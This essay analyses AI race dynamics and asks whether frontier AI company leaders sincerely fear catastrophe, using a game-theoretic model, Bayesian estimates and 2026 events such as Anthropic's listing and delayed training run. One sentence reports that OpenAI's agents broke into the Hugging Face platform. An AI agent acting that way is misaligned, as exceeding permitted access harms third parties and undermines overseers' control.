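In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modelled a more general race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team scores 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e*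 if another team wins safely, so *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses

s = μ ÷ (n × e)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution, and there is no disaster. Four teams choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the four disliked losing half as much, they would go back to full safety.

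The risk of disaster rises when teams know more about their competitors. If every team can see every other team's skill, the leading team's safety level can be no higher than its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If it took more care than that, the runner-up would gain by taking less care and overtaking it. Leads are often small, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 61% with four teams, and from zero to 42% with two.

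All the teams in this model know exactly how likely a disaster is, yet they still cut corners on safety. An observer who concluded from their haste that they did not believe in the danger would be wrong.

The leading companies resemble the teams in the 2013 model that can see each other's progress. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI has begun to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards common standards. Such openness raises the risk in the 2013 model, but the teams there cannot make agreements. Companies that want to agree on limits need a way to check on each other.

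### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outpaced its safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with a policy under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

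In the five-company game, the old policy committed Anthropic to losing 37 points when it could have lost only 30. Once that commitment seemed likely to apply, a leader would want to drop it whether or not he was worried about risk, so the change shows little about how much risk Amodei believes there is. It shows more about how far to rely on Anthropic's other promises. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Like the commitment Anthropic withdrew, that promise would apply when stopping would hurt the company.

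*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a similar pledge from OpenAI's charter, to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, so it can avoid ever acting on the pledge without breaking it.

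Anthropic described the competitive pressure to investors in its prospectus. It considers frequent releases necessary, and they also increase customers' usage and therefore revenue, according to a draft that Wang and Soni (2026) describe in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. They point out that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a second warning from the prospectus, that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures and that Anthropic's own approach may not fully reduce the resulting risks. Together, the two warnings describe the middle column of the table, in which the company loses revenue by stopping and most of the danger remains.

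David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, was more critical of the document. He told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

### Amodei's case for shared limits

Amodei's September essay divides his plan by who has to agree. Anthropic would immediately and unilaterally give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would have to coordinate to limit the rate of progress, and some forms of coordination would need government support because they are "legally challenging". Governments would make any agreements with authoritarian states.

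He writes that he had not asked for a slowdown earlier because nobody could have made good use of the extra time in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a meaningful way. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so another year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In the game, this argument makes a joint slowdown more beneficial now than it would have been in 2023. The argument is plausible, but it also excuses him for not asking for a slowdown in the years when Anthropic grew fastest.

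The November essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Besides risk assessments, companies would have to submit to independent tests and admit embedded evaluators. A government body could block unsafe models, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes his reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

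Amodei's most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, so it is asking for a legal limit four to six times as long as the one it has accepted alone. A worried leader in the five-company game would do the same, taking the precautions that set the company back little now and asking for the more burdensome ones to apply to everybody. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race, shows that the company will sometimes do more than the minimum.

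Some critics think Anthropic's chief executive asks for too little in calling for an AI slowdown. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Others suspect the chief executive of seeking protection from competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. According to Ya Libnan, Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" in the September essay "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting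 the company that is winning set the pace.

The suspicion is reasonable, because an unworried leader whose company is in front might pass the test by supporting limits that keep all companies in their current order. But the details of the November essay fit this explanation poorly. A long waiting period would most hinder companies that rely heavily on their own models for research, such as Anthropic. A company seeking protection would also want a single federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both in passages that Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, writing that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from liability.

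### How Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg answered

Altman had moved towards the idea of a slowdown before Amodei's September essay. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, Axios reported. He answered the essay within hours in a post promising to admit independent evaluators on the same terms (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

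In their November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman come close to describing the game when they say that OpenAI makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They add that its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new threshold of capability, so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. They do not say who would enforce this or ask for a law, and without enforcement each company still has to trust its rivals.

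Musk said he agreed with Amodei, according to Wheatley. Musk has enough control over SpaceX to impose a waiting period like Anthropic's at xAI immediately, so his agreement would be more convincing if he had announced one.

Zuckerberg was the exception. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that in September he implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. In the game, a refusal is evidence that the leader is unworried, which fits what Zuckerberg has said in public.

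### "Others would do it anyway"

Critics find the argument from competition too convenient because it lets a leader warn about AI's risks while still profiting from it. When Altman called for limits in November, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically called it a pity that nobody was in a position to act. The AI Daily Brief saw merit in the complaint that AI companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

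The argument is also very hard to prove wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a company had stopped. In the game, each of the five leaders can truthfully say that leaving the race would lower the risk by only 1 percentage point. Together they are responsible for 20 points of avoidable risk, but each can feel responsible for only a small part of it.

The figure of 1 point may also be wrong, because it assumes that the other four companies would continue at the same speed. Companies race partly because their rivals do. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, it induces others to race as well. If a leading company's departure slowed the rest enough to cut the risk by more than 8 points, a worried leader in the game should stop even if the others don't.

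Google's releases in late 2026 do not show how a rival responds when one company slows down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and some people contrasted this with Anthropic's caution. But Anthropic did not announce its training delay until 30 November, so Google could not have been responding to it. Companies also plan their releases months ahead.

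Bankers made the same argument before the financial crisis. In July 2007 the Financial Times asked Charles Prince, chief executive of Citigroup, about the easy credit that was funding company buyouts. He said things would get complicated when the money dried up, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He resigned that November, after Citigroup announced billions of dollars in losses, mostly on mortgage securities rather than buyout loans. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary at the time, recalled in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010) that at a dinner in June 2007 Prince had asked whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks.

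Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, was aware of the danger, though an outsider who looked only at the bank's lending might have concluded otherwise. But he was wrong about his options. JPMorgan Chase began to cut its exposure to risky mortgages in late 2006 and came through the crisis in much better condition, so one bank could avoid part of the boom without ruining itself, even though the others carried on. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a bank that avoids bad loans protects itself whatever its rivals do, whereas a careful AI company could still be harmed by a catastrophe that a rival causes.

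### Lobbying as a test

A leader who says "I would slow down if the others had to" can support a law that makes everyone slow down. Supporting it doesn't prove that the leader's estimate of the rivals is right, but a leader who opposes such a law can't use those rivals as an excuse for the pace.

Private agreements are a less useful test because they may be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent a coordinated pause. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Anthropic has asked regulators what safety coordination they would permit. Antitrust law can explain why the companies have not signed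 a pact to slow down, but not why a company opposes a bill, since competitors may generally lobby for legislation together.

California's SB 1047 was an early and fairly credible test, because the legislature passed it in 2024 before the governor vetoed it. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill's enforcement. After they amended it, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk said California should probably pass it, even though it would have covered xAI.

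Anthropic's later record is more consistent. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the company had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. Anthropic already published most of this information, so its support was weak evidence that it was acting on his concern about risk. In the same essay he went further, asking for mandatory testing modelled on aviation and a government power to block or reverse a release. This partly answers the complaint in Transformer that his January proposals were too timid for the danger he described. He also promised substantial financial backing for the proposal, though lobbying for a law still costs much less than obeying it.

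OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company called for such rules in September 2026. Brockman, who signed the November essay with Altman, had earlier been one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that Chris Larsen, a billionaire who was funding Bores, said the group wanted to send a message that it would "crush" anyone who proposed clear guardrails. Brockman made the donations personally and may have changed his mind since. Altman is not responsible for them, but they are relevant, along with the essay, to judging whether OpenAI's leaders would accept binding limits.

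Google and Meta do worst on this test. Transformer reports that both back California Leads, a political fund that spent $2.4 million on state legislative races in four days in spring 2026. That spending doesn't prove that they oppose every safety rule, since the fund has other interests too. Demis Hassabis supports international regulation, but he controls neither Google's political budget nor its releases.

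xAI sued to overturn Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the suit. That looks inconsistent with Musk's support for SB 1047, but the Colorado law deals mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A person can oppose it and still fear a catastrophe.

### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has both demanded more from AI companies and restricted them. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. The dispute was still unresolved in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Transformer reports that OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted terms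 that allow any lawful government use. A chief executive thinking of defying the government on safety would have seen that it could punish the company and that rivals would take the work.

Within months, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding weaknesses in software. According to Transformer, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, officials apparently feared that the model's abilities would fall into the wrong hands and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The White House had no specific legal authority to block the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relationship with an administration that had already designated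 it a risk.

Stronger measures followed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Neither episode is much evidence of what Amodei or Altman believes about risk. An unworried chief executive would have obeyed too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If the models withheld in 2026 are counted as signs of sincerity, these should be left out.

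President Trump has nevertheless refused to slow AI development in general. In September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). His officials often treat the technology as a contest with China. Transformer quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over". Amodei partly agrees, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and use some of the resulting lead to be careful. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been on the opposite side from Amodei on China all year.

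Trump's opposition affects how much the leaders' statements reveal. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would also need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to win them over without weakening the rules until they were not especially useful.

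A chief executive who endorses strict limits now can expect never to be bound by them, so even one who is unworried about risk might endorse them for the publicity. The statements of September and November are therefore weaker evidence of fear than they would be if the president were ready to sign the bill. Anthropic still takes a risk by making such statements. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called its leader "an ideological lunatic", and every public call for regulation may lose the company more goodwill in Washington, while Altman and Musk risk less when they agree with someone else's proposal.

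The new Congress could provide a better test in 2027 of whether competition explains a company's conduct. Wiblin expects bipartisan majorities for tighter controls on chip exports, and sees signs of veto-proof support for mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and "kill switches". He also thinks legislators could require companies to secure their models against theft before training more powerful ones. That rule has a realistic chance of becoming law, and would delay training at any company with weak security. If a leader who called for shared limits in November sends lobbyists to remove the rule from the bill, competition will no longer explain the lobbying.

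## Constraints the chief executive chose or could escape

Pressure from investors, contracts and rivals can explain why a chief executive who worries about AI keeps building it, but several of these leaders brought that pressure on themselves. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, Musk later started xAI, and Amodei started Anthropic with six colleagues. They raised the money and signed the computing contracts, and Musk and Amodei took their companies to the stock market. Critics can therefore argue that someone who truly feared AI would never have put himself in this position, and that the constraints are evidence that he doesn't believe his own warnings. This objection applies mainly to founders, since an appointed chief executive such as Sundar Pichai inherited Alphabet's stockholders and competitors.

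Critics are right that a constraint the chief executive chose is a weaker excuse than an imposed one. How much weaker depends on when he chose it and what alternatives he had. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is reasonably consistent with founders who were worried about AI risk. xAI's founding in 2023 and Anthropic's listing in 2026 are harder to excuse.

### Adding the choice to the calculation

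The earlier formula treated other people's wish to continue as unrelated to the leader's beliefs. An observer can correct this by counting the acceptance of the constraints as a separate piece of evidence:

P(accepts and continues | credence) = P(accepts | credence) × P(continues | has accepted, credence)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worried leader would accept such constraints with probability 0.5 and an unworried one with probability 0.9. Accepting them then favours "unworried" by 1.8 to 1. With discretion at 0.3, the decision to continue favoured "unworried" by 1.26 to 1, for a combined ratio of about 2.3 to 1. An observer who starts at even odds should lower the probability that the leader is worried to 31%, compared with 44% if other people had imposed the constraints.

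The figure of 0.5 is a guess, and the answer changes a good deal with it:

| Chance that a worried leader accepts | Ratio from accepting | Combined ratio for "unworried" | Probability of "worried" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.26 | 44% |

Founders also chose constraints that make it easier to slow down. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic's founders let trustees with no financial stake elect most of the board. An unworried founder might do the same to attract recruits, but would have less reason to. If 40% of worried founders and 20% of unworried ones would set up such a body, its existence favours "worried" by 2 to 1, which nearly cancels the 2.3 from the investors.

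### Building AI because others would

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the staff earn start-up-like pay.

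Altman had no AI company to defend at the time, so he did not invent this argument later to excuse OpenAI's growth. But he was seeking support from Musk, a potential donor who was already worried about Google, and may have been telling him what he wanted to hear. Musk testified at the 2026 trial that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to a company with "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (Associated Press, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026).

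Altman and Musk were also planning an open letter on AI regulation. In June 2015 Altman proposed delaying it until the laboratory was under way, partly because he expected more people to support it then, and Musk agreed (Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). The delay could have been sound tactics, since people listen to those who build a technology, but it also meant that Altman would start building before he asked for limits.

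Amodei's concern about AI also began before he had a company. He writes that he entered the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and soon faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read paper on AI accidents. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). An unworried researcher would have had good reasons to stay, since OpenAI had Microsoft's money and the best language model of the day. Ambition could explain the move, as could fear, but Anthropic's founding is poor evidence that Amodei was unworried.

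The emails and the 2016 paper therefore support the claim that these founders sincerely wanted influence over a technology they expected others to build. In the calculation, that moves a worried leader towards the bottom rows of the table. Their sincerity doesn't show that they were right. OpenAI's founders set out to counter Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and Musk started xAI to compete with both. Each time, people who feared the existing developers added a new one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified for Musk, told the court that this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

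### What the founders knew when they chose

Leaders can also say that they knew less about the danger when they took on investors and contracts, but this is only partly true. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" the year before. However, they could not know how quickly AI would improve or how much money developing it would take.

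Old choices are weaker evidence of a leader's current beliefs if the leader's views have changed. Suppose that 60% of leaders who are worried today were already worried when they accepted the constraints, compared with 20% of those who are unworried today. The chance of accepting is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 for a leader who is worried now and 0.82 for one who is not. The ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.24, and the combined ratio from 2.3 to about 1.6.

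Musk cannot use this defence for xAI. He registered the company in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Less than two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, which he had signed, calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He announced xAI that July. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligent AI. During the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told lawyers that Musk "despite these risks" was creating a company in the same field.

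No AI investor or employee could have forced Musk to start xAI, so he was almost entirely free to decide. He said at the launch that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. The only argument left for founding the company is that others would build advanced AI anyway. Of all the founding decisions, this one best fits the critics' case, although it may reflect Musk's values more than his estimate of the risk, as may xAI's later conduct.

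### How small steps add up

OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving because it wanted to build the most capable AI itself. A laboratory that studied safety on smaller models could have managed with much less. OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk proposed making OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, which he called the only path that could "hope to hold a candle to Google", according to Fortune (2024). Altman and his colleagues instead created a for-profit arm in 2019, took Microsoft's investment the same year and completed the recapitalisation in 2025. According to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*, OpenAI argued in court that it had to become commercial to pay for its research, and that Musk had supported this.

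Anthropic's funding also grew in stages. It raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, when it had about 40 people. Amazon committed up to $4 billion in 2023, and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 and $65 billion in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). The November listing and a private sale of shares then brought in more than $107 billion, which is less than twice the May round but over 800 times the first.

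A series of small steps can be substantial evidence of a leader's beliefs even when each step is almost no evidence on its own. Suppose a leader reaches the present constraints in ten steps. After taking all the earlier steps, a worried leader takes the next with probability 0.933 and an unworried one with probability 0.99. Each step taken favours "unworried" by only 1.06 to 1. But the chance of taking all ten is about 0.5 for the worried leader and 0.9 for the unworried one, which gives the original ratio of 1.8 to 1.

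The small steps are a weaker excuse for Anthropic's founders because they could see unusually well where those steps led. Four of the seven co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size. In a 2023 pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The founders may not have expected to need $100 billion, but they expected the cost to keep rising steeply.

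### Expecting to stay in control

A worried founder might accept outside money if he expected to be able to stop later. Altman's early plans for OpenAI included a way to do so. In an email of 20 November 2015 that OpenAI later published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders.

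The founders soon disagreed about who should have control. Greg Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to Altman as chief executive, but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge". Musk did not get the control he wanted and left the board in 2018. Altman kept his position in 2023 only because investors and employees defeated the directors. OpenAI's history supports the claim that its founders expected to stay in control, but it also shows that they could not rely on doing so.

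Anthropic's founders planned more carefully, giving themselves a narrow majority of the votes on general matters just before the listing. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) describes this arrangement as "insulating its leaders from market forces". It makes selling shares to the public easier to reconcile with fear of AI, but if the founders kept the power to ignore stockholders, they cannot later blame stockholders for the company's speed.

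### Anthropic's decision to list

Anthropic's listing is the best recent test because Amodei chose it fully aware of the danger he describes. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, which it said gave it "the option to go public" (Anthropic (2026)). OpenAI also filed confidentially that month, according to Bloomberg's *‘Ill-advised moment’: OpenAI’s Altman rules out 2026 IPO amid AI safety fears* (2026). Altman decided in September to postpone OpenAI's listing, which shows that a frontier company could wait, whatever his motives were.

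Anthropic could also have delayed its listing. Mowshowitz calculated that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and its cash would have covered the following year's computing commitments without the listing. It needed the new money to keep growing after that. In its prospectus, Anthropic gives a safety reason for growth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* summarises this reason as a paradox in which Anthropic must make AI more powerful to make it safer, yet more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. A company that accepts this reasoning can justify almost any expansion on safety grounds.

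Personal wealth is another possible motive. The founders sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, for about $1.9 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put their combined stake at nearly $150 billion at that price, so they sold only a little over 1% of it and were not rushing to cash out before a disaster or a crash. But they now have a great deal to lose from a slowdown, since a 25% fall in the share price would reduce their combined wealth by more than $37 billion. Amodei also told CNBC that Anthropic would like to borrow in the debt markets at some point, which would mean it had to satisfy lenders too.

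The listing is stronger evidence that Amodei is unworried than Anthropic's founding is, because by then the company had cash, the example of a rival that was waiting, and five more years of evidence about AI. It is still only moderate evidence. Seven founders and a board shared the decision, and a worried person might also have wanted the money if he believed that the leading company has the most influence over safety.

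### Would a successor be less careful?

Even a leader who cannot change his company can resign. The usual defence of staying is that the board would replace him with someone less careful. The philosopher Bernard Williams published an example in 1973 in which a chemist called George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Two AI leaders with the same fears could therefore disagree about whether to stay.

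The defence works only if the board would choose someone less careful. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they appointed Emmett Shear, who two months earlier had publicly argued for sharply slowing AI development. At Anthropic, the trustees elect a majority of the board, which would choose Amodei's successor. Musk and Zuckerberg can choose their own successors, so the defence hardly applies to them. The defence is more plausible for Altman now than in 2023, because the directors who appointed Shear lost their dispute with him.

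The leader's own caution must also affect what the company does. Suppose that if chief executives decided everything, the risk of catastrophe would be 5 percentage points lower under the present leader than under his successor. The difference is 4 points if discretion is 0.8, but only 1.5 if it is 0.3. If a public resignation would lead to laws that cut the risk by 2 points, the leader with more discretion should stay and the one with less should resign. A chief executive who says he has little power to slow the company down therefore weakens his own case for staying.

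Nobody knows what a chief executive's resignation would achieve, but one researcher's resignation had some effect. Bloomberg reported that Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic on 9 September helped bring fear of extinction into the mainstream, and CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026) reported that more American lawmakers called for new rules after warnings from him and a colleague. Amodei published his call for a slower pace three days after Coxon resigned, but he had probably started working on it earlier, so the timing does not show that the resignation prompted it.

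The argument that a successor would be worse can excuse almost anything, because a leader can nearly always imagine someone worse, and that person could say the same about the next in line. It also becomes more persuasive as the danger grows, which is when the leader has most reason to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that as an organisation does more public harm, its members may become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst. A leader could guard against this by announcing in advance which decisions would make him resign, so that outsiders could check whether he kept his word.

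He could also stay and dissent in public. Amodei's essays criticise the speed of the industry, but they do not name any training run or release at Anthropic that went ahead over his objection. Speaking out became riskier after Anthropic went public. The company warned investors that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. The legal risk did not stop Amodei from publishing his November essay eleven days after the shares began trading.

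### Leaders and scientists who left

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 at 75, after a decade there. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He had recently decided that AI might surpass people much sooner than the 30 to 50 years he used to expect, and his departure shows what a person may do when new information changes his mind.

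Hinton did not start or join a competitor, so ambition cannot explain his departure. But he was near retirement and gave up less than a younger executive would have. His resignation is good evidence of his own beliefs but little evidence of Pichai's or Hassabis's. It also didn't visibly slow Google, which announced its next large language model, PaLM 2, nine days after the news.

Sutskever instead left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after helping to dismiss Altman, and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company promised not to release any product until it had built a safe superintelligence. He gave up a senior post because he wanted to build AI differently, so his departure is not evidence that he would refuse to build it.

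Amodei had done much the same when he left OpenAI, where he was vice-president of research, at the end of 2020. One small sign that he already took safety seriously is that, according to Mint, he helped present a trophy of a golden donkey's backside to an intern whom Musk had called a "jackass" for challenging him about AI safety at a company meeting. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he had left because of the Microsoft deal. He said arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

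Amodei could have argued in 2020 that he should stay at OpenAI because a successor would be less careful. Instead he left, handing its research to people he trusted less and taking several of its most safety-minded staff with him, evidently because he thought he could do more good elsewhere. If he now says he must stay at Anthropic for the same reason, he has to explain why that reason is sufficient now when it was not in 2020.

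## Actions that say more about the individual

Some of a leader's actions are much better evidence of his beliefs than his company's general course. The best evidence comes from actions that pass four tests:

1. The leader could decide on the action alone.
2. It cost him something he values, such as money, influence or a lead over rivals.
3. It went against what the people around him were pressing for.
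4. No other motive explains it as well as his beliefs about risk do.

If a chief executive needed other people's agreement to act, the action may reflect those people's beliefs instead. A chief executive who isn't worried about risk may make a gesture that requires little sacrifice for the publicity, or give in to pressure to avoid a fight. If a lawsuit or a shortage of chips would have led to the same decision, the decision is weak evidence of the chief executive's beliefs, even if it required a large sacrifice.

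Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is fairly good evidence of his own beliefs, since he needed nobody's permission and gave up unvested shares. Staying is much weaker evidence of what a person believes. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

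In his essay of 30 November, Amodei gave two reasons for postponing Anthropic's next pretraining run from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei denied that any security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if its progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January.

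Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and running models for customers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that it was now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. That is only about 2% of its staff, but a company that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to take senior engineers off its next product.

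When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic's rule is to wait 14 days before using it to develop the next one. Safety work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the company might lengthen the wait. The rule restricts something important, because METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to the company's own use of AI. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the two weeks, so Anthropic gives up only the new model's advantage over the old one.

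Anthropic's other work continued, including smaller experiments and the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The blog Tech Trenches points out that the delay affected a training run outsiders couldn't see and the general release of some newer models, while the products that brought in money that quarter arrived on schedule.

#### The prospectus and the share price

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the risk factors of its October prospectus, where, as Tech Trenches noticed, it wrote that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company told investors the delay was meant to guard against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. A chief executive who was not worried about AI risk would also want to stop a rival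 from stealing a product worth billions of dollars. In November, Amodei gave alignment as an additional reason, and the commercial motive for that is weaker.

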